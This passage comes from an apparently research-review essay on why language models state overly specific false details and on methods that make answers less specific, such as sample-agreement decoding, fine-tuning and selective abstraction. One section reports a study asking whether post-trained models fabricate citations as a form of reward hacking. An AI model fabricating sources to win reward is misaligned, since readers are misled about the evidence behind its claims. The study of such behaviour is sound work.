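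With the birthplace example, one can see what this does to the level of detail. Suppose writers always know the city, name it 90% of the time and otherwise name only the country. A model that copies them perfectly but is unsure of the city gives these probabilities:

| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | 0.90 × 0.30 | 0.27 |
| "Sydney" | 0.90 × 0.25 | 0.225 |
| "Brisbane" | 0.90 × 0.20 | 0.18 |
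| "Australia" | 0.10 × 0.75 | 0.075 |

The model gives "Australia" a probability of 7.5%, although that answer would be true 75% of the time. Greedy decoding outputs "Melbourne". These probabilities are the best available estimates of what a well-informed writer would put next, so the model has made no mistake in predicting the text. Gao stresses that this kind of failure is silent, and nothing in the output marks the city as a guess.

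The same reasoning applies to asking questions. A writer who knows the subject rarely needs to ask for clarification, so a model that copies the writer asks just as rarely, however much information it lacks. Conversely, a model that has more information than the writers it copies can be expected to give less detail than it could.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) connects the problem to research on imitation learning, where experts often act on information that the learner can't see. A learner that naively copies them can take unsafe actions while predicting that each one will be safe. One existing remedy is to collect training data while the learner acts, and to ask the expert only what they would have done.

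Experiments with invented people show that predicting text is enough to produce false details. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on biographies of 64,000 such people. When tested on people outside that set, the models still favoured particular false details, but with less confidence than for people they had seen. This fits the imitation account, in which a model that is unsure of a detail spreads probability over several values but still includes the detail.

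### Testing the imitation account in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers also train a model to imitate examples of good answers. If those answers contain facts the model has not learned, they may teach it to state things it doesn't know. *PRISM* (2026) cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which training a model on new facts increased hallucination once it had learned them.

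In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested the idea with two of Meta's early LLaMA models. They had each model answer a set of TriviaQA questions and made a training set from its answers by keeping the correct ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either its own set or the 13-billion-parameter model's set, which should contain more answers that the smaller model doesn't know.

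The table shows the results on 17,524 new questions, averaged over five lengths of training.

| Training set for the smaller model | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| The larger model's answers | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

The number of wrong answers more than doubled, and their share of the answers given rose from 9% to 16%. But the larger model's set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", because that model made fewer mistakes, so the smaller model may simply have learned to abstain less often. It gave about 1,574 more answers, half of them right, as one might expect from a model that has become more willing to answer.

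A clearer test would compare two training sets with the same number of "I don't know" replies. One set would give those replies to questions the smaller model can't answer, and the other would give them to random questions. The experiment also has no answers of intermediate detail, so it tests whether a model answers, not how much detail it gives.

### Whether a calibrated model has to make errors

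In Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements occur in the training text, rather than how often its answers are right. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that reports its confidence accurately and never hallucinates, although the title seems to imply that no such model can exist.

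A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday no longer matches text full of birthdays, so it has a large δ, but its confidence can still match its accuracy perfectly. The same is true of a model that gives only the year. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines to answer anything else.

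The theorem also concerns answers that a model samples from its full output distribution. Greedy decoding changes that distribution, but it can't make a model right about a birthday it has never seen. In practice, the bound means that pretraining alone will not remove such errors, so post-training has to move the model away from the text it learned to imitate.

### Whether test scores shape training

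Benchmark scores affect a model only if developers use them, for instance to decide which training method to keep or which version to release. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage developers to build models that guess. The review of ten benchmarks supports the claim that most tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much those tests have influenced any particular model.

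There is better evidence that a penalty can change a model when it is part of training. Moon summarises an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who trained separate models, each with a different penalty for errors. At high penalties, these models did better than a model whose answers the researchers filtered afterwards by confidence. A single model that was given the penalty in its instructions responded only weakly to it. Training a model under a scoring rule therefore seems to work better than stating the rule in its instructions.

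*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the largest difference between base and post-trained models. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The rate of fabricated references rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in base models generally, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

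This result is what we would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Instruction following could also explain the main result, since a tuned model asked for sources will try to supply them. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and proof would require changing the reward during training.

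The Pythia experiments found that base models also give specific completions about invented people, so the tendency exists before any grading and grading can't be its only cause. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues, who use grading to explain why the errors persist after post-training. The preferences of the people who rate answers may also lead models to give more detail during training, separately from how tests are scored.

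### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| | Facts seen once | Imitation of informed writers | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where false details should appear | Rare facts without a pattern | Wherever writers knew more than the model | Questions where a guess can earn points |
| Before post-training? | Yes | Yes | No prediction |
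| What determines the level of detail | Not covered | The level that writers normally use | The level that the answer key accepts |
| What should change it | Not covered | Less detail in the training text | Credit for broader answers during training |

Imitation best explains why base models give specific completions. The bound on rare facts also predicts that these models will give false answers, but it assumes the form of the answer rather than explaining it. In larger models, wrong answers became more dominant at the first token after tuning. Something in post-training must have caused that change, and grading is one candidate. Moon found a related change in four families of open models, whose overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferred answers than at the stage before. That comparison can't separate the effect of how tests are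 scored from the effect of the preferences used in training.

Two experiments would separate the effects of imitation and grading more cleanly. In the first, researchers would train base models on biographies that give full dates for well-known people and only years for obscure ones. If imitation sets the level of detail, the models should give only a year for an unfamiliar name, even without a reward for it. In the second, researchers would train two copies of one base model on the same questions. The first copy would get credit only for the exact date, while the second would also get partial credit for the year. If grading matters, the second copy should fall back to the year more often when its sampled answers disagree about the day.

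## Whether people and reward models prefer detail

Developers also train assistants on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will choose. Training then pushes the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer an exact date to a year and don't check it, the assistant can learn to give exact dates even when it has grounds only for the year.

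### Readers accept some error in exchange for precision

In one of the experiments behind Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), people saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They also saw the correct answer, 159, before choosing the better estimate. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that about 90% chose "140–150", although only the wider range contained the correct answer.

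The preferred estimate was wrong, but not by much. Yaniv and Foster measure an error relative to the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalised error = (true value − midpoint of the estimate) / width of the estimate

The normalised error is (159 − 145) / 10 = 1.4 for "140–150" and about −0.06 for "50–300". For "130–132" it would be 14, and they suggest readers may dislike such an error more than an equally large one in a vaguer estimate. In their model, readers add up accuracy and informativeness, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other.

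The same calculation gives some idea of how readers might judge a wrong date. "April 20, 1991" for David Lean's death is four days off and claims a precision of one day, so its normalised error is about −4. Names are harder to fit into this model. "Melbourne" is wrong for someone born in Sydney, regardless of the distance between the cities.

In an earlier test, reported in Yaniv and Foster's *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for quick estimates. For federal spending on education, one aide answered $20–40 billion and the other $18–20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. A score that combined an estimate's error with the width of its range predicted which aide participants would rather consult again.

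Participants in these tests knew the right answer, but a listener usually learns it later or never. Yaniv and Foster point out that a speaker gets immediate credit for being informative, but gets credit for being accurate only once someone can check. A rater who compares two chatbot replies without looking up the facts is in the listener's position, and can see which reply has more detail but not which details are false.

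### How people choose the detail of their own answers

People also give up some accuracy to be informative, but they adjust the level of detail to what they know. In the first study of their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. The students answered each question as if a friend had asked it, choosing one of several scales that ranged from the whole possible range to an exact value. When they chose the finest scale, they were right 56% of the time. If they had used it for every question, they would have been right about 5% of the time.

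Their answers were still too narrow to be reliable. Overall, 55% contained the truth. Another group was asked to give ranges that would contain the truth 95% of the time, but only 43% of their ranges did, and the typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach the target. This group's ranges were not significantly wider than those of the students who answered as if to a friend.

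*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) studied how people choose between a precise answer and a broad one. Forty students answered 40 questions twice, for example by placing the fall of the Berlin Wall within a 2-year range and within a 10-year range. They then imagined testifying as an expert before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

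| Questions | Share of all questions | Fine answer correct | Coarse answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student chose the fine answer | 41% | 50% | 88% |
| Student chose the coarse answer | 59% | 21% | 67% |
| All questions | 100% | 32% | 75% |

The students' chosen answers were right 59% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always given the coarse answer, and 32% if they had always given the fine one. They became less specific mainly where the specific answer was likely to be wrong, as a Gricean retreat requires.

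In a second experiment, 32 students also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They gave their fine answers an average probability of 45%, but only 28% were correct. They gave their coarse answers an average of 71%, and 65% were correct. Even when a student was equally confident in a fine and a coarse answer, the coarse one was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right. People therefore seem to underestimate how much extra detail raises the risk of error, which leads them to choose fine answers too often.

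Goldsmith and colleagues explain the choices with a simple rule, in which a person gives the most precise answer whose chance of being right passes some threshold. Ellinger and Groh apply the same kind of rule to a model's sampled answers. Goldsmith's rule accounted for about 90% of choices, compared with 76% for a rule that weighed the two answers against each other. Participants also lowered their threshold and gave more fine answers when a correct fine answer earned relatively more money, much as a scoring rule can make a specific guess worthwhile for a model.

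### When people know too little for a useful answer

If people relied only on a confidence threshold, someone who knew almost nothing about when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* might have to answer "between 1880 and 1970". Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, suspected that people avoid answers this broad because they sound ridiculous, even if this means giving a narrower one they don't believe.

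In one experiment, 24 students answered 20 moderately hard and 20 very hard questions. They were told to be as helpful as possible to a friend within the limits of their knowledge. They could give a range of any width, and they rated each answer's chance of being right. Their average confidence was 71% on the moderately hard questions and 60% on the very hard ones, and their accuracy fell from 63% to 37%. If they had used a single confidence threshold to choose the width, they should have been about equally confident in both sets of answers, because they could always widen a range.

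Ackerman and Goldsmith then estimated each student's threshold from the pattern of confidence ratings, and the thresholds averaged 69%. Students went below their own threshold on 27% of the moderate questions and 45% of the very hard ones. A second way of estimating the thresholds gave higher rates, 35% and 56%, but a similar gap. Overconfidence can't explain these answers, since the students rated them as doubtful. The students weren't using the rating to warn the friend either, because a second group that gave no ratings chose ranges of about the same width.

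Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore add a second threshold, the least informative answer a speaker considers acceptable. When no answer passes both thresholds, people tend to give a detailed answer and accept that it is less likely to be right. In a further experiment, participants could avoid this conflict by replying "don't know".

People, like language models, give more detail than their evidence supports when they know little and feel obliged to answer. This complicates Grice's picture, in which an exact answer signals that the speaker has evidence for it. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that an overly precise guess isn't necessarily irrational overconfidence, because it can be reasonable to accept a lower chance of being right in exchange for a more informative answer. Someone asked to predict an election may name one candidate because "one of these two" would be less informative. But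 that defence applies to answers the listener understands as guesses, and an assistant that states a date without qualification doesn't make clear that it is guessing.

Goldsmith and colleagues recount a study in which witnesses to a filmed robbery were about 90% accurate both soon after the film and 40 days later, because they gave coarser answers at the later date. The Pythia models, by contrast, mostly completed sentences about invented people with specific details. The human experiments used numerical questions and mostly students, so they don't show whether people choose between naming a city and naming a country in the same way.

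### When added detail makes a claim seem more likely

Readers in the United Nations experiment knowingly accepted an error, but detail can also mislead people about how likely a claim is to be true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and about 85% chose the second.

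Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call the mistake of judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy. They explain it by resemblance, since the description of Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller.

One objection is that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their choice would be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error became less common, but 57% still made it.

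The effect also appeared in forecasts. One group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, yet its average estimate was higher, at 3.1% compared with 2.2%.

The added details in these examples make a story more coherent, but an exact birthday does not, since "April 20" fits David Lean no better than "April 16". The conjunction fallacy is therefore better evidence about invented explanations, motives and events in a long reply than about dates. It would suggest that a rater may find a false account more believable when it includes a plausible cause.

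### Rating schemes that reward specific replies

Sometimes raters favoured specific replies because they were instructed to. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone wrote "I love tennis", a reply about the tennis player Roger Federer counted as specific, but "That's nice" didn't, because it could follow almost anything.

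Its successor LaMDA, which Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described in *LaMDA* (2022), used such ratings in choosing its replies. The system generated several candidates, removed unsafe ones and ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Between two equally sensible and interesting replies, LaMDA would therefore choose the more specific one. "Specific" here meant that a reply fitted its context, so "I don't know when he died, but I love his films" can be specific without giving a date. Still, naming a player or a date is an easy way to earn points for specificity, and a reply earns none for leaving out a doubtful detail. LaMDA's developers assessed separately whether sources supported its factual claims.

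Both systems are several generations old, and their rating schemes don't show how developers train current assistants. Later tests of question answering did use similar instructions, however. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, cite two evaluations, from 2024 and 2025, that tell human raters or language models acting as judges to favour more specific answers. They object that such schemes treat detail as good in itself and overlook the errors it can introduce. A high score under these instructions is also weak evidence of what the raters would have preferred without them.

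### Reward models can favour both confidence and vagueness

Reward models learn from many comparisons, so they can pick up preferences that nobody wrote into the instructions. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues gave reward models replies with high or low confidence scores attached. The models tended to favour replies with high stated confidence, regardless of the quality of the answer. Training an assistant against such a reward model would teach it to sound confident.

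This result does not imply a bias towards detail, because the experiment changed the stated confidence but not the level of detail. A reply can express high confidence in a general answer or doubt about a specific one.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined vagueness, length, lists and headings, jargon, and flattery. The researchers rewrote replies to increase one of these features at a time, then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. Overall, the models chose the reply with more of the feature in over 60% of the pairs, and their choices differed from people's in about 40%.

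The bias towards vagueness is evidence against the idea that reward models simply favour detail. It doesn't conflict with the bias towards confidence, because a reply can be vague and still sound certain. A reply full of sweeping, hard-to-check statements could satisfy both biases.

A vague reply in this sense also differs from a coarser answer. If the question is when David Lean died, "April 1991" leaves out the day but still makes a claim that a reader can check, whereas "He died after a long and distinguished career" avoids the question. A reward model could favour vague essays and still prefer a full date to a month when the question asks for a date. Researchers could test this by giving a reward model four replies that are identical except for the date: April 16, 1991 (correct), April 20, 1991 (wrong), April 1991 and 1991. If it scored April 20 above April 1991, and did the same across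 many such questions, that would be direct evidence that it encourages over-specific errors.

### Judges who can check the facts

Goren and colleagues tested something closer to the choice between a detailed reply and a safer one. They used a method that replaces doubtful claims in a long reply with less specific ones, and paired 100 of the revised replies with the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without being told which version was which. It was told to choose the reply that would be more useful to the person who asked, considering both correctness and relevant information, and not to favour a reply for its length. It could look at up to two web sources per pair.

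By majority, the judge preferred the less specific reply in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. The result depended heavily on which model had written the replies:

| Model that wrote the replies | Less specific reply preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |
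| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

For the four open models, the less specific reply won 55 of the 64 untied pairs. For GPT-5.2, the original won 12 of 15. Goren and colleagues suggest this is because, in many of the pairs that GPT-5.2's less specific replies lost, both versions were about equally correct and the original had more information or was better organised. The less specific version won when it removed an important error and kept most of the answer. On this reading, the judge valued detail when it reduced accuracy only slightly, which is close to how people weighed detail against accuracy in the human experiments.

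The judge was a language model, so this is only indirect evidence about users. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority verdict on 25. More importantly, the model could look facts up. A rater who can't might prefer the original more often, because its errors would look like useful information.

The comparison does not isolate detail either, because making a reply less specific also changed how many of its claims were true, and often its length and wording. In the United Nations experiment, the two estimates were equally short and differed almost only in their numbers, but participants knew the answer and saw no fluent prose. Neither experiment shows how much an exact but unverified detail adds to a reader's trust in a chatbot's reply when length and fluency stay the same.

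## Experiments that make answers less specific

People and reward models may encourage detail, but researchers can test whether a model could have given a correct, less specific answer by changing how it decodes or what it learns from. If the model then correctly answers "1991" where it used to give the wrong exact date, and the change supplied no new facts, it already had the information it needed to give the year.

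Cutting every date down to the year, the crudest change, nearly doubled Ministral 3 3B's accuracy in Ellinger and Groh's tests. But it also discards days and months that the model gets right. Asked when the actress Judy Garland was born, Ministral correctly gave June 10, 1922 in 19 of 20 samples. A better method would keep the day for Garland and drop it for David Lean.

### Keeping what several answers share

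DRAG, a decoding method from Yona and colleagues, samples several answers and uses a language model to combine them into one, or to return "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

For example, DRAG should turn the answers "Hamburg", "Hamburg", "Bonn" and "Berlin" into "Germany". An older method, self-consistency, takes the most common answer and would return "Hamburg". Drawing more samples or raising the temperature makes the samples disagree more, so DRAG's answers become broader.

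The paper's abstract reports a gain of nearly 20 points, which is the difference between scores under the two answer keys. DRAG's lead over greedy decoding is smaller. With PaLM 2-M, DRAG raised the share of questions answered correctly at some level of detail from about 50% to 57%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered from 50% to about 61%.

Ellinger and Groh repeated the test on four newer models with 20 samples per question. DRAG raised accuracy on dates from 61% to 71% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 50% to 63% for Gemma 4 31B. It lowered accuracy from 38% to 23% for Ministral and from 14% to 9% for LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model. Some of LFM's outputs repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the answers, so accuracy can understate the knowledge in the samples when a model fails to combine them.

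### A score for detail and errors together

Accuracy alone would favour the broadest answers, so Ellinger and Groh also score how much an answer narrows things down:

gain(level) = log(uncertainty before / uncertainty left at that level) / log(uncertainty before / uncertainty left at the finest level)

For dates, they set the uncertainty before the answer at 1,000 years. A year leaves one year of uncertainty and a day leaves 1/365 of a year, so

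gain(year) = log(1,000) / log(365,000) = 0.54

A correct answer earns the gain for its level, an error costs 1 point and no answer earns 0. These are the scores for David Lean's death:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| April 16, 1991 (the correct date) | 1 |
| April 1991 | 0.73 |
| 1991 | 0.54 |
| The 1990s | 0.36 |
| The twentieth century | 0.18 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| April 20, 1991 | −1 |

Under this formula, a day with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average. If the model is certain of the month, adding the day raises the average score only when p is above 0.87. A century with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.2 ≈ −0.06 on average, slightly less than no answer.

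For places, the measure counts how many of the 1,092 cities in the dataset remain possible. A correct city scores 1, a region 0.80, a country 0.51 and a continent 0.18.

### Training a model on its own agreement

DRAG needs many samples every time someone asks a question. Ellinger and Groh use sampling only to prepare training examples, and the trained model then answers each question once. Their questions are about the births and deaths of 1,640 prominent people, a tenth of whom they kept for testing.

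1. The model answers each training question 20 times at temperature 1.
2. A program works out every broader value that each answer implies. For places, it looks up the region, country and continent in Wikidata.
3. The program selects the most specific value that at least 16 answers share. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value reaches 16, the training answer becomes "I don't know".
4. The researchers rewrite the model's own answers to state only the shared value, and train the model on them.

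The procedure teaches the model to state whatever its samples agree on, without checking that against the correct answer. A much smaller set of examples, with 5% of the weight in training, covers other facts, such as who founded a company. For those, the model has to give the correct description a higher probability than 20 alternatives.

The table shows accuracy, with the average score multiplied by 100 in brackets.

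| Model | Dates, before | Dates, after | Places, before | Places, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% (−74) | 56.0% (3) | 31.1% (−34) | 47.6% (10) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% (−24) | 69.5% (30) | 44.1% (−12) | 31.9% (5) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% (20) | 70.1% (38) | 40.2% (−19) | 65.4% (12) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% (−3) | 62.6% (16) | 59.4% (19) | 61.0% (17) |

Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, and the score improved for every model. The results for places varied more. Ministral's accuracy fell by 12 points while its score rose, because after training it left about 62% of the place questions unanswered and got only about 6% wrong. Ellinger and Groh also report scores without the penalty for errors, and the difference between the two scores gives the error rate.

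By the same arithmetic, every correct place that Qwen gave before training was at least as specific as a city. After training, its correct answers earned 0.46 points on average, a little less than a country earns. Its total credit for correct answers fell from 40 to 30, and its score improved only because it made far fewer errors.

A control experiment with LFM shows that the improvement came from training on values the model's samples agreed on, not from extra training or rewriting. Ellinger and Groh trained one copy on its own greedy answer to each of 2,045 questions, and another on the values its samples shared for the same questions. The first copy got 12.9% of the test dates right, slightly fewer than the untrained model, while the second got 58.2%.

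The date results are clearer evidence than the place results that the models already had the broader facts, because a full date includes the year. For places, Wikidata supplies the country of each city, so training may also have taught the model some geography. Some broad answers may be guesses, since a century is easier to guess than a day, and LFM's best results with a fixed cut came from cutting every date down to the century.

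### The largest model gained least

Training raised Gemma 4 31B's score on dates to 16, but the model would have scored 30 if it had never given more than the year. Ellinger and Groh chose that rule after seeing the test results, so the comparison favours the rule. Still, training did not teach Gemma to choose its level of detail well enough to match a fixed rule.

The training examples may explain why. Ellinger and Groh scored the shared values themselves on people they had set aside during training. The average score was about 45 for Qwen's and Ministral's dates but only 26 for Gemma's. Requiring all 20 samples to agree raised Gemma's average only to 36. Gemma's samples often agreed on wrong details, so the training reinforced some of its errors.

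Gemma improved more when the researchers told it to answer at a level of detail it was confident about and to give a broader answer instead of guessing. Without any training, its score on places rose from 19 to 33, compared with 20 for DRAG. The same instruction made no difference to LFM's accuracy on dates and lowered Ministral's on places from 44% to 37%. A larger model may be able to adjust its level of detail when asked, even if it doesn't do so by default.

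Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on four kinds of question left out of training: authors, spouses, owners and record labels. Accuracy rose for all four models, from 25% to 36% for Gemma. But Gemma went from declining about half of these questions before training to declining only 3% afterwards, and its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%.

When the researchers ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, Gemma's original answer won in 47% of comparisons and its new answer in 14%. For the other three models, the new answers won more often. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that Gemma's original answers won, the trained model had replaced an abstention with an error.

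One possible reason is that "I don't know" was Gemma's training answer for only 105 of 4,339 questions about prominent people, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. Gemma's samples usually agreed on something about these people, so it may have learned to always give an answer, even about less familiar subjects. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 80% cut-off may also have contributed, but they did not train models with other cut-offs.

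The models learned, to some extent, to match the detail of their answers to their confidence. Ellinger and Groh compared the quarter of questions on which each model was least confident before training with the quarter on which it was most confident. In every test, training made answers broader more often in the low-confidence quarter. For Qwen on the four new kinds of question, the odds of an answer becoming broader were about 11 times higher in that quarter, but for LFM on SimpleQA they were only 1.3 times higher.

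### Training for more detail

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) address the opposite problem, where models give less specific answers than they could. For example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have named Honolulu. The researchers train models in two stages to give the most detailed correct answer.

In the first stage, the model answers each question, and the researchers use its answer to choose a training answer. They replace a correct but broad answer with a correct one that is one level more specific, and a wrong answer with "I don't know". They skip the question if the model's answer is correct and already as specific as possible.

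The second stage rewards answers by their position on the list, where level 1 is the most specific:

reward = 1/√level if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong

This reward sometimes favours a less specific answer. In the birthplace example, with the country at level 2, the average reward is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 for "Melbourne" and 0.75 × 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.28 for "Australia". The push towards more detail comes mainly from the first stage, which supplies more specific answers whether or not there is any evidence that the model has learned them.

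Cohen and colleagues trained models on 3,000 questions, a third of them from GRANOLA-EQ. The rest have lists of answers, and a longer list counts as more informative. On new GRANOLA-EQ questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.1% to 74.8% in accuracy and from 53.4 to 64.2 in informativeness. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 55.5% to 68.8% in accuracy and from 51.7 to 60.7 in informativeness.

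Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how to answer such questions. Llama reached 71.5% accuracy when the researchers trained it on just the most specific answers, although its informativeness rose only to 58.0. The measures are also hard to compare with those in other papers. In one result, informativeness is slightly higher than accuracy, which the original definitions don't allow.

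These results are compatible with Ellinger and Groh's, because a model can be too vague about one fact and too specific about another. Both methods are meant to match the answer to what the model can support, but Ellinger and Groh reinforce values that a model already repeats, while Cohen and colleagues may train it to state a city it has never learned.

### Replacing doubtful claims in a longer text

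A biography can contain 50 claims, and the model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Goren and colleagues developed Selective Abstraction to change only the doubtful ones:

1. The model writes a reply and splits it into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. It rates its confidence in every claim.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of broader versions and rates those too. The last option is to leave the claim out.
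4. The method selects the most specific version whose confidence passes the threshold.
5. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

They measure the result by risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims that a checking program cannot support with evidence from Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia lacks counts as an error. Coverage is the share of the original information that the new text keeps. To estimate how much information a claim carries, the researchers count how many entries in Wikidata fit it:

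information = 1 − log(entries that fit the claim) / log(all entries of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information.

A biography of the film director George Cukor, written by gpt-oss-20b, shows the effect of raising the threshold. Cukor was born in New York in July 1899 and died in 1983.

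| Confidence threshold | Birth | Death | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | August 4, 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota | August 11, 1993, aged 94 | 70% | 100% |
| 75% | The 1890s, in St. Paul, Minnesota | August 11, 1993, aged 94 | 38% | 68% |
| 98% | The 1890s | "an older adult" at the end of his life | 17% | 18% |

At a threshold of 75%, the answer still included the wrong year of death because the model assigned it high confidence. At 98%, the answer was correct about his birth but gave almost no information about his death.

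Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a curve, and a smaller area beneath it means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Goren and colleagues compared making doubtful claims broader with deleting them. They used requests from FactScore for biographies of 183 people and 76 questions from LongFact on many subjects. The table shows how much smaller the area was with broader claims than with deletion.

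| Model | FactScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Average | 20.7% | 13.2% |

Replacing claims with broader ones did better than deleting them for every model on both sets. If the models had no correct information about the details they got wrong, the broader claims would mostly have been wrong too, and deletion would have done as well or better. This is evidence that models have partial information when they write longer texts, as they do for single dates.

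The series of broader versions contributed less. The researchers tested a simpler method in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim in one step. Compared with this method, their full method reduced the area by only 7% on FactScore and 8% on LongFact. For gpt-oss-120b on FactScore, the simpler method was very slightly better.

The coverage estimates from Wikidata are rough. An AI annotator with web access independently estimated coverage for 500 claims, and only half of its estimates were within 0.05 of the Wikidata ones. The two sets of estimates were still correlated, with a coefficient of 0.75.

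### Setting a limit on the error rate

The Cukor biography had a risk of 38% at a threshold of 75%, so a stated confidence of 75% doesn't mean that a claim has a 75% chance of being right. Goren and colleagues therefore set the threshold with a method based on conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to limit the error rate on new ones:

1. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and a program checks each claim and all its broader versions.
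2. For each claim, the researchers find the lowest threshold at which the method would select a true version. If the original claim is true, this is zero.
3. They sort these n values from lowest to highest and choose the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − target risk), rounded up.

With 99 claims and a target risk of 10%, the threshold would be the 90th of the sorted values. A new claim of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around the 99 values. Ten of those gaps lie above the 90th value, so the chance that the new claim needs a stricter threshold is at most 10%.

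The theorem also includes a formula for how far the actual risk may differ from the target. For 1,000 calibration claims and a 10% target, the formula gives a risk between about 8% and 12% in 95% of cases. But 1,000 claims may come from only 20 biographies. If a model is much more accurate about some people than others, claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, and the actual range is wider.

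The guarantee is an average over claims, so it doesn't limit the error rate in any single reply. It also appears to count dropped claims as correct. If 100 claims lead to 10 errors and 40 omissions, the 10% limit is met, but the reader sees 10 errors in the remaining 60 claims.

The average risk came close to the target when Goren and colleagues calibrated on 30% of the questions and tested on the rest. The method controlled risk less well when they calibrated on LongFact and tested on biographies. A company using this method would need calibration questions similar to those its users ask.

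### Choosing a concept before a word

One researcher who explored Boggust and colleagues' concept graphs proposed outputting the most specific concept whose total probability passes a threshold. This could make repeated sampling unnecessary, but Boggust and colleagues did not test it. The method would require a graph that covers the question. Also, most names and dates have more than one token, so the next token's probabilities are not probabilities of whole answers.

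### Costs of backing off

A method that rewards safe answers can produce uninformative ones, and a higher accuracy score can include many of these. Ellinger and Groh compared the trained models' answers about authors and spouses with stock phrases such as "was written by an author". After training, 19% of Qwen's answers were correct but no more informative than the stock phrase. These made up more than a third of its correct answers.

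Agreement among samples also fails to indicate a correct answer when a model repeats a false association. Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died in Mombasa, but Gemma answered "Nairobi" in all 20 samples when asked where he died. The trained model still answered "Nairobi", and DRAG would too.

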